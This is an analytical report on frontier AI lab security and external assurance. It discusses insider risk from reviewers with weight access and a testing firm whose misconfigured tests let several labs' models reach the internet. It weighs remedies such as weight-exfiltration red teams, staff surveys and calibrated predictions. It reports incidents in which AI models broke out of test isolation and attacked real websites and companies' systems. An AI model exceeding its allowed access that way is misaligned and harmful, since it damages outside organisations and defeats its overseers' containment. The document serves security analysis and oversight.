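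Every outside reviewer with enough access is another insider whom an attacker could gain control of. If the chance of an outsider gaining control of any given person is 1 in 1,000 each year, the illustrative rate used earlier, six reviewers who could reach the weights would add about 0.6 percentage points to a small company's annual risk. A company can reduce this added risk by giving reviewers only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Reviewers who study how a model behaves may not need access to the weights.

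### Four companies and one testing firm

Irregular, whose misconfigured tests let Claude reach the internet, had made the same mistake with other companies' models. OpenAI said its model attacked a real website because the site shared a name with the test's fictional target (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta's model broke into an outside service. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May. Irregular then said that all four companies' incidents were part of one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

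The four companies' tests were not independent of each other, although Irregular is an outside firm and Hurel and colleagues had listed it among a growing number of independent evaluators. Suppose any testing firm has a 5% chance of leaving a connection open. If four companies each hired a different firm and the firms' mistakes were unrelated, the chance of all four having the problem would be 1 in 160,000. If they all hired the same firm and it used the same set-up for each, the chance would be 1 in 20. A customer who saw four companies pass tests by the same firm would likewise have less evidence than four independent tests would provide.

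Irregular also depends commercially on the industry. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that it raised $80 million in 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Nobody has shown that these ties affected its work, and a misconfigured network looks like carelessness rather than bias. But they may have affected how the public learned of the problem. Irregular says it told the companies concerned in late July. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google's confirmation came six weeks later. A testing firm normally owes its clients confidentiality, so outsiders can infer very little from its silence.

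Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for these tests and had fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). However, the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic first disclosed dates from April, and Anthropic did not find it until July.

Irregular was not to blame for all of that summer's incidents. The Next Web (2026) called the firm a single point of failure and included the Hugging Face break-in on its list, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular had nothing to do with that break-in. OpenAI's own sandbox failed in that case. The shared mistake also explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they went on to attack real organisations.

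### What different remedies would reveal

AI companies could give their claims more weight in several ways, and each would tell outsiders something different.

| Remedy | What outsiders would learn | Main cost | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored predictions before tests | How often the staff's stated confidence proves right | Many tests before the score means much | Very little |
| Red team told to copy the weights | Whether those testers could do it from a stated starting point | Scarce specialists and some disruption | A working route, until the company closes it |
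| Anonymous staff survey | Whether staff believe the company's public claim | Little money, but careful design | Little, if only the numbers are public |
| Published scope of tests | How much of the company nobody has tested | Keeping an accurate list of systems | Where to start, if it names the untested ones |
| Incident reports | Which earlier judgments were wrong | Long investigations and bad publicity | Unrepaired flaws, if they appear too soon |

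Scored predictions are the only remedy here that measures calibration directly. Before each red-team exercise, the company's security staff would write down the chance that the testers will fail, and someone outside the company would keep the record. If an engineer believes the chance is p but states q, her expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when she states what she believes. She may still exaggerate if her manager cares more about reassuring customers than about the score.

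Ten exercises would usually be enough to expose staff who say they are 90% confident but are right only 60% of the time. Telling 90% accuracy from 80% would take around 70 full-scale exercises, more than any company is likely to run. Companies could also predict the results of smaller tests, such as whether a tester can get one employee's login. But good calibration on small tests may not carry over to predictions about a months-long operation by a capable state.

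A red team with a specific goal provides the strongest evidence about the security of the weights themselves, provided the company publishes the testers' starting access, time and skills. The company could publish these details once it had closed the routes the testers used. Customers would learn a great deal from reading that four specialists with an ordinary employee's login had failed to copy the weights in six weeks, and the information would be of little use to a thief. The company may have trouble finding the specialists, however. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of AI development and the rising cost of computing are already straining the people who evaluate leading models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that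 evaluators' expertise matters as much as their access.

Surveys are cheaper, and could reveal disagreement like that at MORSECORP, where the head of security disputed the score his employer had reported. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's survey are a useful guide to designing one. METR recommended letting staff give any percentage or adding an option such as "less than 1%", using neutral wording, asking more people, and stating how much experience respondents had with the model. An outsider should also run any survey about security, so that nobody from the company can follow up with the people who gave worrying answers. The company could publish the spread of the probabilities and keep the staff's suggested routes of attack private.

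A company can publish the scope of its tests with little effort, and doing so helps customers interpret its other claims. A pass is much stronger evidence if the testers could attack the servers holding the weights. To avoid pointing thieves to untested systems, the company could give the full list to a reviewer and publish only a proportion, such as "testers attacked 40 of the 52 systems that can reach the weights". But the list will omit any system the company has forgotten. Anthropic overlooked its contractors' rating platforms in its February report, and would presumably have left them off a list of systems too.

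Incident reports let outsiders compare what a company believed with what happened, but early versions are often wrong. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that later edits to the reports on the Hugging Face break-in corrected its stated duration, and that Hugging Face had to correct what it had said about which outside parties were involved. A company that waits for certainty may wait for months, so it is probably better to publish a short first report that gives a date for the full one.

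Companies would be easier to compare if they all had to publish under the same rules. Even then, incident counts would be misleading, because a company that runs more tests and watches them more closely will find more incidents. Readers would learn more from how long each problem lasted and whether the company or someone else found it.

A company that could afford only one of these would probably change customers' estimates the most by having a red team try to copy the weights. Asking staff to predict the result beforehand would add almost nothing to the cost, and if the red team got in, customers would learn whether the company had expected it.
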